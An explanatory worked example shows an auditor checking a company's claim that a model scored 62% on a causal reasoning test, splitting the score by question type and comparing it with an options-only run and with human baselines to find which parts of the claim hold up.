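Suppose a company reports that a model scored 62% on a "complex causal reasoning" test. Each question has four options and one right answer, so guessing would be expected to score 25%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is 3 points, so the model clearly beat chance.

An auditor first reads the answers that the scoring program could not parse. There are only 12, so they could change the score by at most 1.2 points. She then runs the test with the options in three other orders and gets scores between 61% and 63%. The overall score is stable, but it still combines several kinds of question.

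Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately, so she splits the score by question type. She also runs the model with the questions hidden, and asks people to answer 100 questions of each type with the same information the model had.

| Question type | Number of questions | Model | Model, options only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual outcome | 400 | 80% | 45% | 88% |
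| Intervention | 300 | 34% | 27% | 41% |
| Counterfactual | 300 | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| All, weighted by number of questions | 1,000 | 62% | 44% | 75% |

People scored only 41% on the intervention questions, so either the questions leave out something important or the answer key is wrong. She sends the questions back to the test makers and draws no conclusion about the model from its low score, which would otherwise suggest a serious weakness.

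People found the counterfactual questions easy, so the answer key is probably sound. But the model did almost as well without seeing the questions. Seeing them turned 45 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones, a gain of 5 points with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Whether the model guessed the questions or found cues in the options, its 66% score is poor evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

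That leaves the questions about usual outcomes, on which the model gained 35 points from seeing the question and came fairly close to people. The auditor also drops the word "complex", because the company never varied the length of the causal chains or checked that a model had to follow them. Her report says:

"The model answered 400 four-option questions about the usual outcome of an everyday event and chose the answer marked correct 80% of the time (95% interval: 76% to 84%). When it saw only the options, it scored 45%. People scored 88% on a sample of 100 of the questions."
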